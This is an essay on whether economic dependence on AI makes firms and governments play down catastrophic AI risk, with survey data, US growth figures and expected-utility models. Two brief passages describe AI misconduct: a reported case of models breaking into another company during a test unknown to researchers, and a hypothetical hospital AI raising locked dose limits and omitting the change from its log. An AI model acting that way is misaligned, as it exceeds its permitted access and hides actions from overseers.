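# Economic dependence on AI and the playing down of its catastrophic risks

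## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

An actor is economically dependent on artificial intelligence (AI) if stopping or slowing the use or development of AI would greatly reduce its income, growth or ability to function. The actor may be a company that sells AI systems, a government that counts on the growth they bring, a hospital that uses one to plan its operations, or a household whose pension is invested in technology shares. Many AI researchers believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. A common claim is that as people come to rely on AI for money and daily work, they gain a reason to believe it is safe, and so will play down the danger more than the evidence justifies. People who make this claim usually cite tobacco, leaded gasoline and fossil fuels as precedents.

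The idea is older than AI. The American novelist Upton Sinclair, who lost the 1934 race for governor of California, used to tell his audiences how hard it is to explain something to someone "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it". WIST (2020), a collection of sourced quotations, traces the remark to chapter 20 of his book about the campaign, *I, Candidate for Governor: And How I Got Licked* (1935). Newspapers had printed it slightly earlier. Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* cites an instalment of the book in the Oakland Tribune of 11 December 1934, and a posting on LINGUIST List cites the San Francisco Chronicle of the same day. People often credit the remark to the journalist H. L. Mencken, without support.

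Sinclair used the verb "understand", so he was not accusing the man of lying. The politician William Jennings Bryan had made a similar point in 1893, when he called it useless to argue with anyone whose opinion rests on a financial interest and advised outvoting him instead. Bryan's version leaves open whether the man believes what he says and whether he is right. The second question is a problem for the argument because many people earn their salaries from things that are safe.

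### Catastrophic risk and the dispute over its size

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control or damage on a similar scale. This could happen through misuse, as when someone designs a virus with an AI system's help, or through systems that act against their operators' intentions. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test that year, and that the researchers running the test had not known. This was a small instance of the second route, and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic.

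No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases. The best substitute is to pick a class of events that seem comparable, such as new technologies or the arrival of a more capable species, and ask how often those ended badly. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried many such classes to estimate the chance that AI matching people across the board would cause human extinction by 2070. The starting estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The highest is more than 1,600 times the lowest, and none of them yet accounts for evidence about how AI systems behave.

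Surveys of experts do not narrow the risk estimates much. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reported the latest round of a survey that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. In December 2024 the group asked researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

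Estimates of the risk differ partly because people are answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (some 800 million people). According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek, the median expert on the institute's panel put the probability at 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record at predicting events, put it at 0.1% and 2.4%. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts set the threshold at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach it by 2030.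 A speaker can therefore accurately quote either a high or a low number from a respectable survey.

AI models' own estimates don't settle the disagreement either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers and got the figure in its title. But those models learned from human writing, which presumably includes the surveys, and their developers have the most to gain from a low figure. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed not unreasonable, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* in International Business Times.

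There is no agreed correct estimate of the danger against which to check the estimate of an AI company or a minister. Evidence that they are playing down the danger therefore has to show where their estimate came from.

### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. Reliance on AI will become deep.
2. Deep reliance makes it costly to take the danger seriously.
3. Actors who face that cost lower their estimates of the danger, or speak and plan as if they had.
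4. The forces that could correct them are too weak to do so.

Premise 1 is about economic reliance on AI, which can take two forms. Build-out dependence is reliance on the spending, jobs and share prices that building AI creates. Use dependence is reliance on AI systems to do work that people could no longer easily do without them. A country might have a lot of one and little of the other.

Premise 2 depends on what a high estimate would require the actor to do. A developer that could remove the danger with a cheap repair would lose almost nothing by admitting it. Someone whom nobody expects to act on a high estimate, such as a professor with no product, also loses little by giving one. The premise holds when the only adequate response is to slow down or withdraw, because the actor then faces the exit cost, meaning whatever it would lose by giving up or slowing the technology at that date.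 Exit costs usually grow as people forget how they managed before.

Premise 3 concerns motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Premise 4 concerns institutions, including regulators, courts, insurers, journalists, rival firms and voters. These can fail through weakness or through regulatory capture, in which a public authority comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. Premise 4 matters because private self-deception need not lead to public error. If every executive in an industry fooled himself but a competent inspector did not, the danger would still be taken seriously.

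People who hold the scrutiny view think that the more an economy depends on a technology, the more closely people examine its dangers. They can accept premises 1 and 2 in full. Some reject premise 3, arguing that a firm whose whole future depends on one product has the strongest reason of anyone to find a fault before it harms the firm. Others accept that insiders will fool themselves but reject premise 4, arguing that large sums attract outsiders who profit from exposing the insiders or get elected for doing so. These two positions call for different evidence. The beliefs of people inside AI companies are relevant to the dispute over premise 3, but they are weak evidence about whether outsiders correct those people.

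### Four kinds of conduct that look alike

If a company keeps building a system that many experts think is dangerous, and its chief executive sounds relaxed, the executive could be in any of at least four states of mind.

Concealment means publicly denying or casting doubt on a danger that one privately believes to be real. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, alleged something close to this when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. International Business Times quoted him as saying that executives phrase things in the press to sound sensible, but "I hear the same people express fear privately". This is one former employee's account, and establishing it would take documents or more witnesses.

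Motivated discounting is holding a lower estimate of a danger than the evidence warrants because a higher one would have consequences the person wants to avoid. (This is unrelated to discounting the future at a rate of interest.) The person sincerely believes the lower estimate, so a search for lies will find none.

In an open trade-off, the actor states the danger at its full estimated size and accepts it for the gains. Something like this may be common among AI researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10% or higher. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower pace. Unless different people answered the two questions, some who see at least a 10% chance of disaster do not want to slow down. Some may find that reckless, but it doesn't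 play down the risk. Premise 3 has to exclude open trade-offs, because otherwise anyone who carries on with a dangerous technology would automatically count as evidence for the claim.

The remaining possibility is honest disagreement, in which people read the same evidence differently for reasons unrelated to what they stand to lose. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in interviews with scientists and technology executives on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort them into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They had 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about what today's systems can do and that extinction would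 be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

Much of that is probably honest disagreement. But a motive can most easily influence forecasts and causal guesses, because nobody can check them yet. Koçak and her co-authors make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, and they note that a person's private reasoning may differ from their stated reasoning.

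### The test

The four can be separated, at least on paper, by asking what moves when the stake moves. Let *p*(*E*, *S*) be the probability of catastrophe that an actor states, where *E* is the evidence in front of the actor and *S* is the stake, measured by the exit cost. Take a small stake *S*₁ and a larger one *S*₂, and leave *E* alone. The estimate has a motive behind it if

*p*(*E*, *S*₂) < *p*(*E*, *S*₁).

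The inequality does not contain the true probability. That is its great advantage in a field where nobody knows the true probability.

In an open trade-off, a larger economic stake changes what people do but not their estimate of the risk. The simplest rule compares expected losses. If a catastrophe with probability *p* would cause a loss of *L*, and stopping would mean losing a stake of *S*, carrying on makes sense when *p* × *L* < *S*, or in other words when *p* is below *S*/*L*. A larger stake rightly raises this threshold, but someone who also lowers *p* because the stake is large has counted the stake twice.

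Concealment involves a further quantity, the private belief *b*(*E*, *S*). As the stake grows, a concealer's stated *p* falls while *b* stays the same, whereas in motivated discounting both fall. Public statements alone can therefore never show whether someone is lying or self-deceived.

| As the stake grows and the evidence stays the same | Private belief | Stated estimate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
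| Concealment | unchanged | falls | carries on and hides the reason |
| Motivated discounting | falls | falls | carries on in good conscience |
| Open trade-off | unchanged | unchanged | switches from stopping to carrying on once the stake is large enough |
| Honest disagreement | unchanged | unchanged, but unlike other people's | follows the same rule from a different number |

Suppose a hospital group runs its drug orders, rotas and operating schedules on one AI system. In the fourth year, a hospital abroad reports that the same system raised dose limits its pharmacists had locked and left the change out of the log. An outside reviewer with nothing at stake estimates a 10% chance that the same fault will spread through the group's wards within a year, and expects that it would kill about 200 patients. That makes 20 expected deaths. But the staff who knew the old procedures have left, so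 switching the system off would cause delays that kill about 30 patients. Switching it off would be expected to save lives overall only if the chance of the fault were above 30/200, or 15%, so at 10% the board could defend keeping it on.

Four hypothetical boards all keep the system running. The concealing board privately accepts the 10% figure but tells the regulator 2%. The discounting board decides that the reviewer's report lacks context, orders another, accepts the first reassuring one without question, and ends up believing 2%. The open board publishes the 10% figure and weighs 20 deaths against 30 in deciding to keep the system on. The fourth board follows its medical director, who also believes 2%, because the group never installed the module that failed abroad. An observer who sees only that the system is still running cannot tell which board is which.

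If the same report had arrived in the first year, when the old procedures still worked and switching off would have led to 6 deaths, the threshold for switching off would have been 3%. The open board would have stated 10%, as before, but would have switched the system off. The discounting board would also have said 10%, because it had little to lose by switching off. The concealing board would have had no reason to hide its 10%. The medical director would still have said 2%, and so would have kept the system on.

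The discount did no harm to the fourth-year decision, since both 10% and 2% are below the 15% threshold. It does harm later if a second incident doubles the reviewer's figure to 20%, or 40 expected deaths against 30. The open board would then stop, while the discounting board would double its own figure to 4% and carry on.

### Why the test is hard to run on real actors

Nobody can observe what a company would have estimated in its fourth year if its stake had stayed at its first-year level, and in practice *S* and *E* change together. A developer whose revenue has grown tenfold has also seen customers use its systems for vast numbers of hours without a catastrophe, which is a good reason to lower its estimate. It has also seen what the newest systems do in testing, which may be a reason to raise it. The AI Impacts median rose from 5% to 10% in a year when the industry's stakes were rising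 fast. This does not clearly count against premise 3, because the evidence was changing too and the survey probably missed the people with the largest stakes. It drew on people who had published at six academic venues, and its organisers think that it under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, who publish there less and less.

People also choose their employers, so a link between job and opinion need not mean that the job shaped the opinion. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57, which is the order Sinclair would have expected. But the gap between industry and academia is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and it reverses on other statements.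 Industry staff agreed less than academics that safety work wastes time (1.86 against 2.29) and that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (2.71 against 2.93). The industry group had about 18 people and the safety group about 10, so none of these differences is strong evidence. An obvious explanation for the large gap between safety researchers and everyone else is that worried people go into safety research. Field offers another, that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety.

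Departures work in the same direction. If five members of a ten-person team put the danger at 20% and the other five put it at 2%, the average is 11%. If three of the more worried members resign, the average drops to about 7%, though nobody has changed their mind.

Some kinds of evidence partly avoid these obstacles. An experimenter can assign financial stakes at random and show everyone the same facts, though the sums are small and the questions artificial. Comparing a person's estimates shortly before and after they take a new job or receive shares leaves less time for the evidence to change. Internal memos provide evidence about *b* as well as *p*. If an actor demands far more proof of bad news than of good news, that suggests motivated discounting even when their final estimate looks reasonable.

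Motives can also push an estimate up. A safety researcher's grants, a campaigner's donations and an author's book sales may all depend on the danger looking large, so for these people one would check whether *p* rises with *S*. Self-selection also inflates figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject put the median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment in the 40–60% band before anyone had spoken, though it notes that the wording and date differed from those of the researcher surveys. AI companies have been suspected of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. Coxon said that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt", and *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he also accused them of playing down the power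 of what they are building. A company can have an incentive to exaggerate its systems' abilities when talking to investors and to play down their dangers when talking to regulators.

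## How far firms, governments and households depend on AI

In 2026, economies depend much more on building AI than on using it. If companies stopped building AI tomorrow, orders, construction jobs and share prices would fall, but most hospitals and offices would work as before. In an economy that depended deeply on using AI, that work would stop too.

### AI's share of American growth

Estimates of how much US growth comes from AI range from nearly all of it to none, mainly because economists treat imports differently. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces at home. If an American shop pays $500 for a Chinese sofa and sells it for $1,000, GDP mostly records the $500 difference, as Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis explained in ColoradoBiz. When a company fills a data centre with foreign servers, their full cost counts as US investment, but statisticians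 subtract the imports when they calculate GDP. AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board used public statistics to calculate AI's contribution to GDP growth. For software, data centres, power facilities and computers, they multiplied each category's share of GDP by its annualised quarterly growth rate. They then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. Trade statistics don't separate data-centre servers from home laptops, so they scaled the net imports by business equipment's share of this trade.

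Because the formula uses growth rates, an economy that relies on the build-out for growth needs the spending to keep rising, however large it already is. Suppose computer purchases are 2% of GDP and rise by 10% in a quarter. That adds 0.2 percentage points to growth that quarter, or about 0.8 at an annual rate. If purchases then stay at the new record, they add nothing to growth, and if they fall, they reduce it.

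James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, made a similar calculation in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), comparing the second quarter of 2026 with a year earlier. Menzie Chinn made one for the third quarter in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The most quoted figure is an older one from Jason Furman of Harvard, who did not subtract imports from technology investment.

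| Calculated by | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, cited by Knightley | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | – |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points (56% of growth) | 0.73 points (35%) |
| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% |
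| Chinn, on Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | positive | about zero |

Knightley rounds his answer down to "around a third" because some of the computers and software he counted are unrelated to AI. Estimates for 2025 are lower. Oliver Allen of the research firm Pantheon told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 of the 2.5 percentage points of growth in the first three quarters. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo gives the highest recent figure, 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

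Chinn's figure of zero is surprising because the economy grew at a 4.3% annual rate that quarter, its fastest in three years, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). Chinn's figure may be low, since analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) linked the jump in imports partly to companies buying ahead of a December tariff.

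The net figures are the better guide to exit costs because, if American companies stopped building data centres, they would also stop buying foreign chips, and that part of the loss would fall on the countries that make the chips.

### Share prices

AI also supports American spending by raising share prices, because households spend more when their shares rise. Knightley notes that household financial assets have grown from $109 trillion to $142 trillion since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. He assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which adds about $500 billion in spending so far and lifts GDP by about 0.44% today. The estimate is generous because it treats the entire rise in assets as an effect of AI.

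In CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026), Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics gives a similar estimate, that share wealth will add roughly 0.5 percentage points to growth in 2026. If the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, lost 20% of its value, he expects share wealth to reduce growth by about 0.5 points instead, a swing of one point. His colleague Vicky Redwood estimates that a 10% yearly fall in AI spending would directly reduce growth by only 0.1 points.

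This matters for premise 2 (that reliance makes it costly to take the danger seriously). Share prices depend on what investors expect, so a credible warning could lower them before anyone stops building AI. Anyone who holds AI shares can therefore lose money from the warning alone. *As vote nears, Trump's AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that President Trump privately worried in September that public alarm about AI would jolt the markets.

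Firms that depend on AI make up about 70% of the Nasdaq 100 by weight, so the returns of a pension fund that tracks this technology-heavy index depend mostly on AI. Households' stakes are very uneven, though. The richest fifth of American households by income hold 72% of the country's wealth, and the bottom three-fifths hold 15%.

November 2026 was a partial test of this dependence. On the 5th, American shares lost roughly $3 trillion, which Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, linked to Democratic election wins and the passage of most of 41 local ballot measures on slowing data centre construction. The S&P 500 fell more than 11% below its October record but had recovered to 5.3% below it by 1 December, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). A Reuters report, carried by The Business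 Times as *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026), also blamed a leadership crisis at the chip designer Nvidia and worries about circular financing, in which AI companies fund their own customers. The same report put US manufacturing near a four-year high in November. The economy therefore held up for the first few weeks, but households usually take longer than that to change their spending.

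The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff expects a full crash to do much more damage. He told the Los Angeles Times that a fall of 30% or more is "entirely plausible" and, in an economy so dependent on AI, could easily bring a recession and widespread financial distress. Scaled up, Brown's method implies that a 30% fall would cut growth by about 1.5 points, which would slow an economy growing at 2% but not shrink it. On that estimate, a recession would require more than the fall itself, such as failing lenders. Rogoff adds that a government already deep in debt would have less room to rescue them than it had in the global financial crisis.

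### Debt and the revenue that has to come

The danger to lenders depends on how companies pay for the build-out. In January, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest more than $640 billion this year, and by October they had raised that to $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The October figure is about 2.4% of American GDP, although not all of it goes on AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment were only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, since the company also builds warehouses. Goldman Sachs expects the world to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years (Mills 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*).

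Until recently the four companies could pay for all this out of their earnings. In the first nine months of 2025 their operations brought in $144 billion more than they invested. In the same months of 2026 the difference was $1.3 billion, and Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta had stopped buying back their shares, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish financial news article. The four companies have started to borrow. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), they and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, and Bank of America expects spending of up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash coming in.

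A columnist in The Irish Times worked out how much the AI sector would have to earn to justify this. Chips are the largest cost of a data centre, and they wear out or become obsolete in three to six years. To replace them, the sector would need revenue of about 3.5% of US GDP by 2032. Interest, energy, wages and a return for investors would take another 2.5%, making 6% in all, or about $1.9 trillion at today's GDP. Brown's own figure is $2 trillion by the early 2030s, and he thinks the sector is very unlikely to reach it. If customers paid for this only by cutting their payrolls, US employment would have to fall by more than 10%. If the cost were spread across the whole world, everyone would have to buy over €200 of AI services a year. The columnist thinks neither will happen.

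That may be too confident. The three biggest cloud computing businesses took in about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* (2026) gives Amazon's share as $46 billion, and Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* (2026) gives the figures for Microsoft and Google. At that rate the three would take in about $440 billion a year, less than a quarter of what the column requires, and much of it is not for AI. But each business grew by at least 39% in a year, and at 40% a year their total would pass $1.9 trillion in under five years. Few businesses of that size have kept up such growth, and some of the revenue comes from AI developers spending money that the cloud companies gave them.

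### How much people and firms use AI

Many people use AI, but far fewer seem to depend on it. By August 2025, 55% of Americans and 37% of American workers used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, according to Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, and a year later Alphabet announced that its rival Gemini had reached a billion users. A person who asks for one recipe a week counts as a user, however. Only 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month. (That is weak evidence, since people also depend on free email.)

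The US Census Bureau regularly asks companies whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Soto and colleagues report that the share that have is rising and is higher among larger firms, but other surveys suggest that firms with AI use it lightly. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 88% of respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Only 39% reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those put it below 5%. Productivity has not grown noticeably faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others.

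The Los Angeles Times reports that Microsoft, Meta and Walmart are reducing their use of AI because employees spend too much time correcting errors and dealing with security lapses. A firm that can do this loses little by giving up AI, at least for the tasks concerned.

Layoffs suggest that some firms do depend on AI, since an employer that has really replaced its staff with software can't easily go back. By the summer of 2026 employers had cited AI for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24% of the total, according to a count by the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Knightley quotes. But the recruiters warn that naming AI in a layoff announcement can please investors, so some of these cuts probably had other causes.

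### How exit costs grow

Using AI for a single task is easy, but handing over a whole process means connecting the system to a firm's records, rewriting procedures and retraining people. Soto and colleagues list the cost of this work among the obstacles to adoption. A firm that later wants to stop using the system faces much the same cost again, and may have lost the people who remember the old process, as the imaginary hospital group had by its fourth year.

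Skills can fade even when the staff remain. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this evidence is only suggestive. Young workers may also never acquire the skills if firms stop hiring them. A firm that hires no juniors for five years will have nobody with five years' experience, and Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI is slowing the hiring of young people.

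Contracts raise exit costs much faster. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed to buy $924 billion of goods and services and had another $152 billion of leases and other obligations, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). The total is about two years of its revenue. Alphabet could presumably pay to renegotiate some of these commitments.

Public budgets can also come to depend on AI. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that data centres supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in the five localities with the most mature data centre markets. A county at the top of that range would have to raise other taxes or close services if the data centres left. Ireland is spending €19 billion on its electricity system. The Irish Times columnist fears that some of the new capacity will serve data centres that go out of business, and recommends charging data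 centres the full cost in advance.

### The intelligence curse and the case for slow adoption

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine took this argument about public money much further in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They drew on the resource curse, the tendency of many states rich in oil or minerals to govern badly. A government funded by taxes on workers needs them to be educated, healthy and willing to pay, while one funded by oil mainly needs the wells and some soldiers to guard them. They argue that if AI came to do most work, states and companies would earn from AI what they now earn from people, and would have less reason to invest in people or listen to them.

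If they are right, growing use dependence would raise exit costs and also weaken premise 4's correcting forces. A government funded mainly by AI would have the most to lose from restricting it, and the voters who wanted a restriction would have lost their bargaining power. No large state is close to this. Income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in 2025. Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, shows that a windfall need not ruin a government. The argument is strongest if AI replaces nearly all labour, because states still need workers until then.

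Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that dependence on AI will grow quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to reorganise their work around those products. The last step is slow. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. On this view, laws, professions and regulators will have decades to adapt.

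The evidence on use in 2026 mostly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption. Their account doesn't cover the build-out, which didn't require anyone to reorganise their work and went from minor to enormous in about three years. The build-out is also hard to reconcile with slow adoption. If adoption takes decades, the AI sector is unlikely to earn 6% of US GDP by 2032, and the economy's dependence on the build-out will probably end in a crash before it comes to depend deeply on using AI. If the sector does earn that much, adoption will have been much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

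### What a one-year slowdown would cost

Suppose governments jointly banned the building of new AI data centres and the training of more capable systems for a year, but let existing systems run. Redwood's and Brown's estimates give a starting point for estimating the effect on the United States, although Redwood's was for a much smaller cut in spending.

| Who would pay | Rough cost | How solid the figure is |
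|---|---|---|
| US economy, through lost spending on AI | About 1 point of growth | Extrapolation: ten times Redwood's estimate for a 10% cut |
| US economy, through share prices | 1 point if shares fall by 20% | Brown's estimate of the effect; the size of the fall is a guess |
| US federal government | About $100 billion in lost tax | Arithmetic from the two rows above, with federal revenue at 17% of GDP |
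| Taiwan and South Korea | Much of a year's AI chip orders | Guess, but probably the largest loss relative to GDP |
| AI developers | A year of new products, and perhaps their access to investors' money | Guess |
| Firms that use AI | Little, since their present tools would still work | Guess, supported by the evidence of light use |
| Households | Large losses for the richest fifth, small ones for most others | The direction is well supported; the amounts are guesses |

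The first two rows add up to 2 points of growth. Losing that much would bring the US economy close to a standstill in a year like 2026, when quarterly growth has ranged from 2.1% to 4.3% at an annual rate. If Rogoff is right about financial distress, the loss would be larger. On 5 November the main South Korean index closed down 5.3% and Taiwan's 3.2% over the prospect of limits on American data centres, which is at least a hint of those economies' exposure. Samsung and SK Hynix, both Korean, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the memory chips that AI servers need in large amounts.

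Some people would gain from the slowdown. The Irish Times columnist argues that heavy borrowing by technology companies has raised interest rates and squeezed house building, and that the build-out has made electrical equipment more expensive. A family that owns no shares and wants a mortgage might be better off, provided the slowdown didn't turn into a recession.

How much the developers lost would depend heavily on whether their rivals had to stop too. Mills writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep releasing better models to justify their valuations and to keep customers from moving to cheaper ones. Under a joint ban nobody could release a better model, so customers would have less reason to leave. A developer that stopped alone for a year could lose many of its customers for good.

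## When accepting a danger for economic gain is a reasonable choice

A government that rejects an AI slowdown because it would reduce growth by two percentage points may be accepting the danger without understating it. Whether that is reasonable depends on the size of the danger and how much people gain by accepting it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a simple model to examine how high a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth.

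### Scoring a year of life

Jones gives each year of a person's life a score, which economists call utility. Being dead scores zero, and a living person's score rises with consumption, meaning what the person spends in a year. He uses a standard formula in which *c* is consumption and *γ* (gamma) measures how much people dislike risk:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − *γ*), or *ū* + ln *c* when *γ* = 1.

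The constant *ū* sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones chooses it so that an average American values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. With today's consumption set to 1, the formula becomes 6 + ln *c* for *γ* = 1 and 7 − 1/*c* for *γ* = 2.

Both versions give today's American a score of 6. With *γ* = 1, the score rises to 6.7 if consumption doubles and to 12.9 if it rises a thousandfold. With *γ* = 2, the same increases raise it to only 6.5 and just under 7, and no increase in consumption can lift it above 7. Someone with *γ* = 1 wouldn't mind tossing a coin that either doubles or halves their consumption, but someone with *γ* = 2 would refuse any toss that might halve it, however much they could win.

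### The highest acceptable risk

Jones then compares two futures. Without advanced AI, consumption grows by 2% a year forever. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-off chance at the start that everyone dies. He adds up the yearly scores in each future, counting each year 2% less than the one before. One percentage point of that discount is for impatience, after allowing for births, and the other is for the 1% chance each year of dying from ordinary causes.

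With *γ* = 2, the 7s add up to 7/0.02 = 350. The part to subtract shrinks as consumption grows, and comes to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with it. The totals are therefore 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. If the chance of extinction is *δ*, the AI future is worth (1 − *δ*) × 341.7. That beats 325 only if

*δ* < 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

This is the hospital board's rule, *p* < *S*/*L*, applied to everyone. The stake *S* is the 16.7 that people gain from AI, and *L* is the 341.7 that extinction would destroy.

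With *γ* = 1, the same calculation gives 350 without AI and 550 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 350/550, or 36%. Jones's figure is 35% because he used a *γ* of 1.01. He also considered the case where AI halves the ordinary death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the case where it makes everyone infinitely rich immediately.

| What AI brings | *γ* = 1.01 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
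|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the deaths | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The answer varies so widely because the two kinds of people gain very different amounts from wealth. At *γ* = 2, ordinary 2% growth already delivers 325 of the 350 points that infinite wealth would bring, so faster growth can add at most 25. At *γ* = 1, faster growth raises the value of the future by more than half. Longer lives change the answer for cautious people because an extra year of life is worth 6 or 7 points, however rich they already are. Jones describes longer lives and extinction as being "in the same units".

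It isn't clear which column is right. Jones prefers a *γ* above 1, because at 1 or below people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, an implication he dislikes. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York cites studies of what people pay for safety. In these studies, people who are 10% richer value their lives 5–10% more, which implies a *γ* of about 0.3 to 0.8. A *γ* of 2 would imply about 22% more. On that evidence, people should tolerate even more risk than the left-hand column allows. But the studies compare people on ordinary incomes, and the model depends on how somebody fifty times richer would value their life. A well-informed person could defend a limit of 2% or of 35%, so accepting a 10% risk isn't in itself a sign of bad reasoning.

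### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The first model offers only two choices, to have AI or not. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumed that AI is coming and asked how much income people should give up to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a death rate of about 0.3%.

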